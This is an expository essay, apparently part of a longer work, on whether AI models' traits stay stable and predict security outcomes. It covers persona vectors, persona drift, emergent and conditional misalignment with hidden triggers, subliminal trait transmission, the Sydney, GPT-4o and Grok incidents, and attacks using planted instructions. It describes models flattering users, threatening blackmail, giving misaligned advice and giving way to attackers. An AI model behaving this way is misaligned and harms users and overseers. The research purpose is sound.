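The alert agent's logs show how it behaved with one set of weights, one system prompt and sessions of a certain length. Suppose two such agents escalate 90 per cent of doubtful alerts in every weekly test for a year. The vendor then trains both to write in a friendlier tone. Afterwards, the first still escalates 90 per cent, but the second escalates only 60. The earlier tests could not have revealed this difference, because they showed only that each agent's tendency was stable while conditions stayed the same, not whether it would survive retraining.

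Researchers can learn which kind of stability a model has only by changing something and measuring again. They can measure behaviour, as in the tests described so far, or look for the trait inside the network and track how it changes.

### Finding a trait inside the network

Each layer of a network represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these activations that corresponds to a trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find one from a trait's name and a short description of it. The researchers tried it on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, mainly for three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

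For sycophancy, the software writes prompts that bring out opposite behaviours, so that the model flatters the user in one answer and is candid in the other. The researchers then average the activations over all the tokens of each answer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to altruism, adds a filter. A second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and a pair counts only if the answer that should show the trait scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. The persona vector is the average difference over the remaining pairs:

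v = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

Here n is the number of pairs, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the average activations for the answers with and without the trait in pair i. The subtraction removes what the two answers share, such as the topic, and keeps what differs.

In an invented example, each token's activations consist of two numbers. If flattering answers average (3, 1) and candid ones average (1, 2), subtracting the second from the first gives v = (2, −1). Software monitors the trait by taking the dot product of new activations with v, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The average flattering answer scores 5 and the average candid one scores 0. A new answer at (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is four-fifths of the way from the candid average to the flattering one.

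To steer the model, software adds a multiple of the vector v to the activations while the model writes. *PERSONA* (2026) gives the rule as h ← h + αv, where h is the activations and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. In the example, an α of −0.8 moves the new answer to (0.9, 1.8), and its dot product with v falls to 0.

Steering is the main evidence that a vector can cause a trait and not just correlate with it. When the Anthropic researchers added the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts, and the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user. The vectors were also useful for monitoring, because a vector's activity before the model began its answer predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. The researchers tested this with system prompts that encouraged a trait to different degrees.

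They also fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, in this case one that produced bad traits. Training on wrong answers to maths problems, for example, made a model more evil and sycophantic and less truthful. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed the change but made the model less capable. Adding them during fine-tuning worked better. The added vector already supplied the shift towards the trait, so training built less of it into the weights, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly fell.

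The vectors could also identify risky data before training. The researchers picked the conversations that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector from a large collection of real ones, and training on them produced the most sycophantic model. This worked even after another model had removed the visibly sycophantic answers. Some of the conversations that activated the vector were requests for romantic role play, which a person checking for flattery might well have approved.

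A "sycophancy vector" may capture something closer to a local trait than to sycophancy in general. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narration. Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. In one 8-billion-parameter model, each kind of vector was on average the most effective on the kind of text it came from. Earlier work on the Big Five human personality traits also found directions that were effective for reading a trait but weaker for changing it, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026).

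### The default persona and what moves it

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to locate the whole default persona rather than a single trait. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts per role. They discarded answers where the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the model's activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

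They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant lay close to the evaluators' end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the others. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average of the role vectors. Much of this axis probably exists before post-training, because applying it to base models made their text more likely to describe therapists, consultants and other helpful humans.

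To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues used three stronger models to play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved every model well away from it, regardless of which model played the user.

Drift was more an immediate response to the user's latest message than a gradual wearing down of the persona. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. Ordinary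 requests could also reverse the movement. In one test, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and a series of how-to questions brought it back towards the Assistant. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

Models were more likely to give harmful answers the further they were from the Assistant, but distance alone did not determine their answers. A model's distance from the Assistant after one turn of playing a role correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful request in the next turn. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

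Lu and colleagues then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis and τ is a floor. If the activations' component along the axis is above the floor, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If v has length 1 and the component is 2 below the floor, the rule adds 2v, which raises the component to the floor. The researchers applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Doing so cut harmful answers to prompts that impose a harmful persona by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Those prompts had worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter of them would still succeed. In replayed conversations, the capped Qwen stopped endorsing a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and the capped Llama recognised suicidal statements that the ordinary version had encouraged.

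None of the three models was among the strongest even when the study appeared, and none used step-by-step reasoning. The study also used simulated users. Its sessions lasted only 15 turns, which is the most important limitation for the alert agent.

### Long working sessions

Research on drift began with chat. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which an older Llama model drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined work more like the alert agent's. They collected 57 real sessions with agents, mostly for software engineering, and the longest ran to thousands of steps.

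The researchers copied the session at chosen points, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the work. They compared these answers with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length. A judging model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant). In the main comparison, 23 models continued from one long Claude session, and 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after filler. A typical change was from "I don't have preferences" to a firm choice of Python.

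This result and the finding that coding keeps models close to the Assistant don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues tracked activations during short coding chats, while Ding and colleagues scored how models talked about themselves after long ones. If an agent starts saying it likes Python, its manner has changed, but we can't tell much from that alone about whether it still checks the evidence.

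Unexpectedly, drift was already present at the first point measured, about a tenth of the way into a session, and declined slightly afterwards. When the software replaced a long history with a summary, as many agents do to save space, drift neither reset nor grew. Text from shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so working material in general probably causes the drift, rather than anything that builds up in a particular session.

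The measured size of the effect depends on the judging model. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judging models disagreed even on the direction of the average gap. They agreed better on which models drifted more. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between them, so newer models are evidently not always steadier.

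Long sessions had mixed effects on the models' work. Some models broke a simple instruction to output one command with no introduction, and some wrote far longer answers. But when models continued the same task with tools, the history improved their next tool call because it contained the file names and errors they needed. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the default manner in nearly all the models. On other formatting tasks, a similar reminder that did not mention the persona worked just as well, so the benefit may come from any fresh instruction.

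### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of a conversation end with the session, but training affects every later session. Training on a narrow task can also make a model hostile on unrelated ones, which is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

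Rewarding wrong answers also made models misaligned, even though a reward only scores an answer and provides no examples to copy. The OpenAI researchers took this to mean that the network already had a representation of general misalignment that training could easily strengthen. They looked for it by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the network's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in some reasoning models' notes.

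*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. Misalignment training strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results fit the persona selection model.

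Later work has narrowed the claim. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team observed misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. In their own tests with insecure code, the effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also appeared late in training. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill the training was meant to teach.

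*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds support for the effect in large models. Training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports that a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but that models could again move back and forth between aligned and misaligned states once the researchers controlled for superficial features of the data, such as answer length.

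In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They excluded questions from the same subject area as the training data, and scored each increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B. The two newest models changed least, which is encouraging, but Qwen's low score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left part of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score.

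A single misalignment score can also miss a change. The models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight original questions, yet they had become more discriminatory. When two fine-tuned models had identical scores on those questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28. A vendor who reports that an update left "alignment" unchanged may therefore have missed an increase in deception, the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets.

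### Training for warmth

Many vendors train their models to be friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer tone while preserving the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

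The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models', which is less than the 10 to 30 points given in the study's abstract. The average increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. When the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

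Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the resulting models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' shorter replies explained very little of the difference. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests as often as before. A vendor who ran only those tests would have concluded that only the tone had changed.

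Training for warmth made models agree with factual errors, whereas telling models to be agreeable hardly affected how often they changed sides in Han and colleagues' moral dilemmas. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed. But when Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into a system prompt instead of training the models, the loss of accuracy was also smaller and less consistent. They suggest that training on warmth also strengthens agreement because the two occur together in human conversation. Training data with examples of kind disagreement might make models warm without making them more likely to agree, though nobody has yet shown this.

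### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that this can pass on tendencies that the text never mentions. They told a small version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

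Misalignment passed between models in the same way. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write number lists, and removed 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666. A copy of the original GPT-4.1 trained on these lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for copies trained on lists from well-behaved models. A copy trained on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school maths problems did so about 8 per cent of the time.

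The lists do not contain a code that any reader could learn to decipher. Showing them to a model in a prompt had no effect, and training on them mostly failed when the two models had started from different weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the older model, the teacher, has moved away from the shared starting weights by a small step d. Its outputs then differ from those of the new model, the student, by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. The dot product of the two steps is

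d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever text they process. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds. The theorem covers only one small step, so it does not show which traits will pass to the student, or how strongly, over the many steps of real training.

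Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In the open models that Nief and colleagues examined, a preference was passed on only when the addition was neither too small nor too large, and not at all when they trained every weight. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one setting, a Qwen model trained to favour wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt, close to the 9 per cent it showed before training.

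But the title probably goes too far. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works, but Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as training all the weights. If that description is right, LoRA can't be the whole explanation. If a vendor trains each new alert agent on the last one's reports, reading those reports would not reveal everything they pass on.

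### Three public episodes

Three well-known failures had different causes, although the public saw much the same thing each time, a familiar chatbot suddenly behaving like someone else.

In February 2023, according to Anthropic, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began calling itself Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. Sydney was an internal code name from the chatbot's standing instructions. Long conversations were the main trigger for the behavior. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke answers in a tone it had not intended, and it limited users to five turns per session. People who asked only a few ordinary questions usually got ordinary answers. Bing was too new to have an established character to lose, so the episode mainly showed that Microsoft's short tests had not covered long conversations.

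The change to GPT-4o in April 2025 came from training. OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Starting a new session did not remove the tendency, because it was in the weights. OpenAI first softened it with a new system prompt, then restored the previous version within days of the release.

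In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic comments and sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the cause was an update to the software around the model, not the underlying model itself. According to the company, the update restored old instructions for 16 hours, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Some of those posts were extremist, so the conversation influenced Grok's replies as well as the instructions. If xAI's account is accurate, Grok's earlier manner depended on a few lines of instructions staying the same.

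### Repairs that hold only under familiar conditions

Developers who find a bad trait will try to train it away, and the first results looked promising. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress emergent misalignment on their test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested repaired models further with questions made to resemble the original bad training data.

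Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. Adding a system prompt that asked for the answer as Python text raised that rate to 25 per cent. With the same prompt, a model trained on a mixture with only a fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time. Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code had the same weakness, even with 10,000 conversations.

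Topics other than code can also trigger misalignment. The researchers trained another model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 9 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The researchers also returned to a dataset in which users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. It had seemed harmless in the original experiments, but GPT-4.1 trained on it was misaligned when the prompt said that the task was educational.

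These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that bad training simply replaces a good character with a bad one. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", which appear only with certain cues. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explains the pattern without personas, reporting that models behave worse the closer a prompt is to the training data in their internal representations. If either explanation is right, a repaired model can pass a test made of ordinary questions and still fail when its work resembles the training data.

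The same reasoning applies to good traits. If a vendor used mostly phishing reports to train the alert agent to be careful, the agent may be most careful with alerts that resemble those reports. Weekly tests on similar reports would give steady scores without revealing this unevenness, so the team would also have to test the agent on unfamiliar kinds of alert.

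## Whether a model's traits predict security outcomes

Suppose the alert agent stays careful through long sessions, new system prompts and the vendor's updates. This matters to the team only if careful agents let fewer attacks through. Writers who advise security teams to consider a model's personality rely on four premises, though they seldom state them:

1. Models differ reliably, so a difference that appears this month will appear again next month.
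2. They differ in behaviour that affects security, such as how often they write exploitable code or obey a stranger's instructions.
3. The difference survives an adversary who is looking for exceptions.
4. The trait label tells the team something that a direct test of the behaviour would not.

Letting an agent close alerts on its own because of its personality requires all four conditions. A more modest use, such as deciding which of three vendors to test first, does not require the third condition.

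### Coding personalities

The trade press took up the idea from Sonar, which sells SonarQube, a program that scans source code for bugs, security flaws and poor structure without running it. For *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025), Sonar gave five models the same 4,442 Java assignments and scanned the results. It measured three "personality traits": how much code a model writes, how complicated the code is, and how many explanatory comments it contains. It then gave each model a name that resembles a description of an employee. Sonar's paper on the same data, *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), reports the number of vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. "Blocker" is the highest severity rating.

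| Model | Sonar's name for it | Lines of code | Vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 lines | Blockers, % of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Senior architect | 370,816 | 141 | 0.38 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Balanced predecessor | 288,126 | 116 | 0.40 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Efficient generalist | 209,994 | 112 | 0.53 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Unfulfilled promise | 196,927 | 123 | 0.62 | 70.7 |
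| OpenCoder-8B | Rapid prototyper | 120,288 | 67 | 0.56 | 64.2 |

Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4 has the fewest vulnerabilities per line of code but the most in total. The rate per line matters more to a team that needs a given amount of code, and the total matters more to one that needs a given set of tasks completed. More verbose models tended to have fewer vulnerabilities per line (correlation of −0.84) but more in total (+0.85), though with only five models, neither correlation passes the usual significance test.

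The severity figures are also easy to misread. Sonar describes Llama's security as remarkably poor because 70.7 per cent of its vulnerabilities were blockers. But multiplying each model's blocker share by its number of vulnerabilities gives 87 blockers for Llama and 84 for Claude Sonnet 4, nearly the same number on the same assignments. Sonar also warns that Claude Sonnet 4's bugs and vulnerabilities were almost twice as likely to be blockers as its predecessor's. Its figures support this for bugs, where the share rose from 7.1 to 13.7 per cent, but for vulnerabilities the share rose only from 56.0 to 59.6 per cent.

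"Personality" in this work means a writing style plus an error profile, meaning the mistakes a model makes and how often. Both are useful, but a trait is a tendency across many situations, and the published profiles come from a single programming language, with every model at a temperature of 0. Nobody has shown that a model that writes long Java programs also writes long incident reports, or that it checks evidence more thoroughly. The data don't support everything the job titles imply, since people expect a senior architect to have judgement as well as a habit of writing long programs. Sabra and colleagues use the same data to stress how alike the models are. In all five, about 2 per cent of the flagged problems were vulnerabilities, 5 to 8 per cent were bugs and the rest were signs of poor structure. They say their goal was not to rank the models.

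SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the personalities when they appeared. Ten months later, *Understanding LLM Coding Personalities Is Now Key to Developer Improvement* (Madou, 2026), a guest article for eSecurity Planet, still used the same five models. Madou is the chief technology officer of Secure Code Warrior, which trains developers in secure coding. The article compares choosing a model to trusting a senior architect rather than a junior programmer with a critical application. It says GPT-4o tends to avoid the most serious security issues, but Sonar had said this about GPT-4o's bugs, not its vulnerabilities, 70 of which were blockers. A reader who chose GPT-4o for sensitive work because of that summary would have been misled. Madou's main advice is to review AI-written code as strictly as human code and to train the reviewers, which is sensible whether or not models have personalities.

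### Differences between newer models

Sonar's later tests support the first two premises better. The table shows blocker vulnerabilities per million lines of code, from Sarkar's *New data on code quality*.

| Model | Blockers per million lines |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 High | 16 |
| Opus 4.5 Thinking | 44 |
| GPT-5.1 High | 53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198 |

Chance is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. The result can also be the same whether vulnerabilities are counted per line or in total. Sonar reported that a version of GPT-5 had 0.12 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines and 60 in total, both lower than for any of the original five models.

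These rates can be steady even when individual results vary. Sonar's *OpenAI GPT-5.5* describes that model's vulnerability rate as consistent across runs, while Sonar's *Claude Fable 5 built a Java module in 13 minutes* warns that nobody can predict which vulnerabilities will appear on a given run.

The rates may not hold from one version of a model to the next. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same tasks and found that vulnerabilities rose from 68 to 197 per million lines. Blockers fell from 18 to 9, but vulnerabilities of the next severity rose from 20 to 125. Much of the increase came from weak cryptography. The newer model also solved more of the tasks. Whether it counts as more secure depends on which severity a team worries about.

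### Tests from outside Sonar

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested code by running attacks on it rather than using a scanner, which flags known patterns but doesn't show that an attack works. They took 150 vulnerabilities, most of them publicly known, and removed the code around each one at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. Six agents had to write the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and replayed an attack against it while it ran.

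The agents' code worked in 74 to 91 per cent of the 450 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the code both worked and resisted the attack. For the last column, the researchers repeated the test with one added sentence asking for secure code.

| Agent | All tasks | Java | Python | PHP | All tasks, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 25.1 | 34 | 24 | 9 | not tested |
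| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7 | 16 | 38 | 20 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0 | 17 | 33 | 8 | 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3 | 18 | 32 | 14 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0 | 10 | 27 | 8 | 19.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.4 | 11 | 24 | 5 | not tested |

The top two agents are only two tasks apart overall, but the better choice for a team may depend on the programming language. Claude Fable 5 was secure about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in Java, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better in Python and PHP. This resembles the "if this situation, then that behaviour" profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in children. The figures for each language rest on only 22 to 35 vulnerabilities, and each agent tried each task once, so some of the pattern may be luck.

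The reminder raised three agents' scores by 16 to 21 points, while the best and worst agents in the main test were only 9 points apart. A team could therefore gain more by adding a sentence to its prompt than by changing vendors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about 1 point, so models also differ in how much a reminder helps them.

Wu and colleagues also had security experts read 20 failed attempts by each agent. Kimi-K3 tended to treat the description as complete and left out any defence not listed there. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the description was unclear. These patterns are more like traits than comment density is, because a habit of allowing things by default could appear in many kinds of work. But the experts found the patterns by sorting past failures, and nobody has yet used them to predict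 new ones.

The agents also had similar strengths and weaknesses. All six failed to write secure code for the same 252 of the 450 tasks. They did best with memory errors, where careful programming is enough, and worst where the defence depends on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply may reveal. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and descriptions, though it ranked in the middle of the group.

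In a smaller study, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) draw a more sceptical conclusion than their data can support. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for the same three office scripts and had Claude Code review all nine. Each assistant's scripts had 12 to 14 of the 17 types of vulnerability, and nine types appeared in code from all three assistants. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the task and not on the model. However, they told Claude Code to list at most five problems per script, and it listed 45 in total, so every script reached the limit. The total therefore can't show whether one assistant's scripts had more problems than another's.

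### Giving a model a trait and measuring safety

Those tests compare models without assigning them traits. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, assigned traits to GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three Llama models to see what changed. They used the 104 adjectives from Serapio-García and colleagues' work to set each Big Five trait to low, medium or high in the system prompt. A low-conscientiousness prompt, for example, described the model as extremely careless and lazy. The models then took standard tests, most of them multiple-choice.

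Conscientiousness had the largest effects. The table gives average scores, in per cent, across several wordings of the high and low prompts.

| Test | What the score measures | High | Low | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.9 | 66.5 | 2.10 |
| ETHICS, commonsense part | Everyday moral judgement | 69.2 | 54.9 | 2.29 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 86.2 | 82.2 | 0.95 |
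| WMDP, cyber part | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 67.4 | 64.8 | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | Changing an answer when challenged | 29.3 | 76.1 | −2.14 |

The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within each condition. On TruthfulQA, a difference of 13.5 points divided by a standard deviation of 6.4 gives 2.1. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large, but that convention comes from studies of people, who vary a lot. Here the standard deviation reflects variation from wording and random draws, which is often small, so a difference of less than 3 points on the WMDP test counts as a "large" effect of 0.96.

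The sycophancy result is the most relevant to the alert agent, because an agent that drops a correct verdict when someone objects is a security problem. Models with the careless persona changed their answer after a challenge 76 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the conscientious one. About three-quarters of their first answers had been right, so most of the changes must have been for the worse. Han and colleagues found no such effect when they assigned agreeableness, so the result depends on the trait, the wording or the task.

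Other results are harder to interpret. Fitz and colleagues count lower WMDP scores as a loss of safety, although the test measures knowledge that could help an attacker. They give an effect size of 1.78 for MMLU in one place and 0.95 in another. They report that low conscientiousness alone substantially reduced general-knowledge scores, but that the combination of low conscientiousness, low agreeableness and high neuroticism reduced them by less than 3 points. The same combination reduced GPT-4.1's score on the commonsense part of ETHICS by 26.4 points. They acknowledge that small changes in wording can cause large swings in results.

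The experiment shows that a system prompt can change scores on safety tests. It doesn't show that a model's own level of conscientiousness predicts how safe it is, because the researchers assigned the trait. Unsurprisingly, a model does worse when told to be extremely careless, and no team would deploy an agent with that prompt. Prompts that a team might use had smaller effects. Prompting for high conscientiousness raised scores on the duty-based part of ETHICS by 3.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.9 for Llama 3 70B.

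*The Shadow Self* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents given cautious and public-spirited personas showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of 17.6 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent for agents given the opposite personas. The largest gap, 8.75 percentage points, was between the risk-averse and risk-tolerant personas. Telling the alert agent to avoid risk might therefore help, but most of the misaligned behaviour would probably remain. Assigning a persona can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, though *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026) reports that further training can reduce this effect.

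Links between personality and safety may not carry over from one model to another. *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such links, tested two sets of 16 small models, one Chinese and one English. Other researchers had trained each model in a set to have a different Myers-Briggs type. Within each set, the 16 types scored about the same on general ability but differed on toxicity, privacy and fairness. However, models that leaned towards "feeling" did better on privacy and fairness in the English set and worse in the Chinese set. The personality questionnaire was also unreliable. Agreement between tests with the answer options in different orders was below a kappa of 0.5 for every model, so the researchers averaged 30 tests.

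In the study's best-known result, steering a model from one type (ISTJ) to another (ISTP) improved its privacy score by about 43 per cent and its fairness score by about 10 per cent. These are relative gains, so an increase from 30 to 43 points would count as 43 per cent. Like the results from Fitz and colleagues' prompts, this shows that an intervention changed a score. A security team that knew only a model's type could not have predicted the change, because some types had different implications in the two sets of models.

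Vicente makes a more recent argument for testing stability in *When Your AI Assistant Starts Playing a Role*, an article for security managers. Vicente and colleagues had 15 models answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different personas, ten times each. Model family explained most of the differences in how consistently a model answered as the same persona, and Claude models were the most consistent. Within a family, larger models changed their answers more when the persona changed. Vicente recommends reviewing and testing system prompts as carefully as other security policies. That is good advice, but the evidence is questionnaire answers, which often don't predict what a model does.

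### An average against an attacker

Suppose the alert agent resists 99 per cent of malicious attempts to make it close an alert, and that the attempts are independent. It resists all of 500 attempts with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The probability that it fails at least once is therefore

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

After 69 attempts, the attacker has an even chance of having succeeded at least once. The table gives the probability of at least one failure for other cases.

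| Resistance to a single attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

The same 1 per cent failure rate has different consequences when nobody is attacking. If the agent mishandles 1 per cent of 500 ordinary alerts, the team has about five mistakes to find and correct, compared with about fifteen for an agent with a 3 per cent error rate. That difference matters in routine work, but the two agents are almost equally vulnerable to an attacker who needs only one success and can try 500 times. A team can use an agent's average tendency to estimate its routine workload, but not to guarantee that an attack will fail.

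Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If one kind of trick in a hundred always works and the others never do, an attacker who repeats the same trick 500 times has only a 1 per cent chance of success. One who tries 500 different tricks has a 99.3 per cent chance, the same as with independent attempts. A trick that works on one customer's agent may also work on every agent with the same weights and a similar prompt. Attackers also learn from their failures, which a test that uses a fixed list of known attacks will miss.

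A stable trait may even help attackers. *LoopTrap* (2026) planted malicious instructions in material that agents were working with. It reports clear differences between models and attributes them to stable behavioural tendencies. An attacker can use such a profile to choose an attack, just as a defender can use it to choose a model. For instance, if an agent reliably gives in to impatient managers, an attacker can send it messages that seem to come from one.

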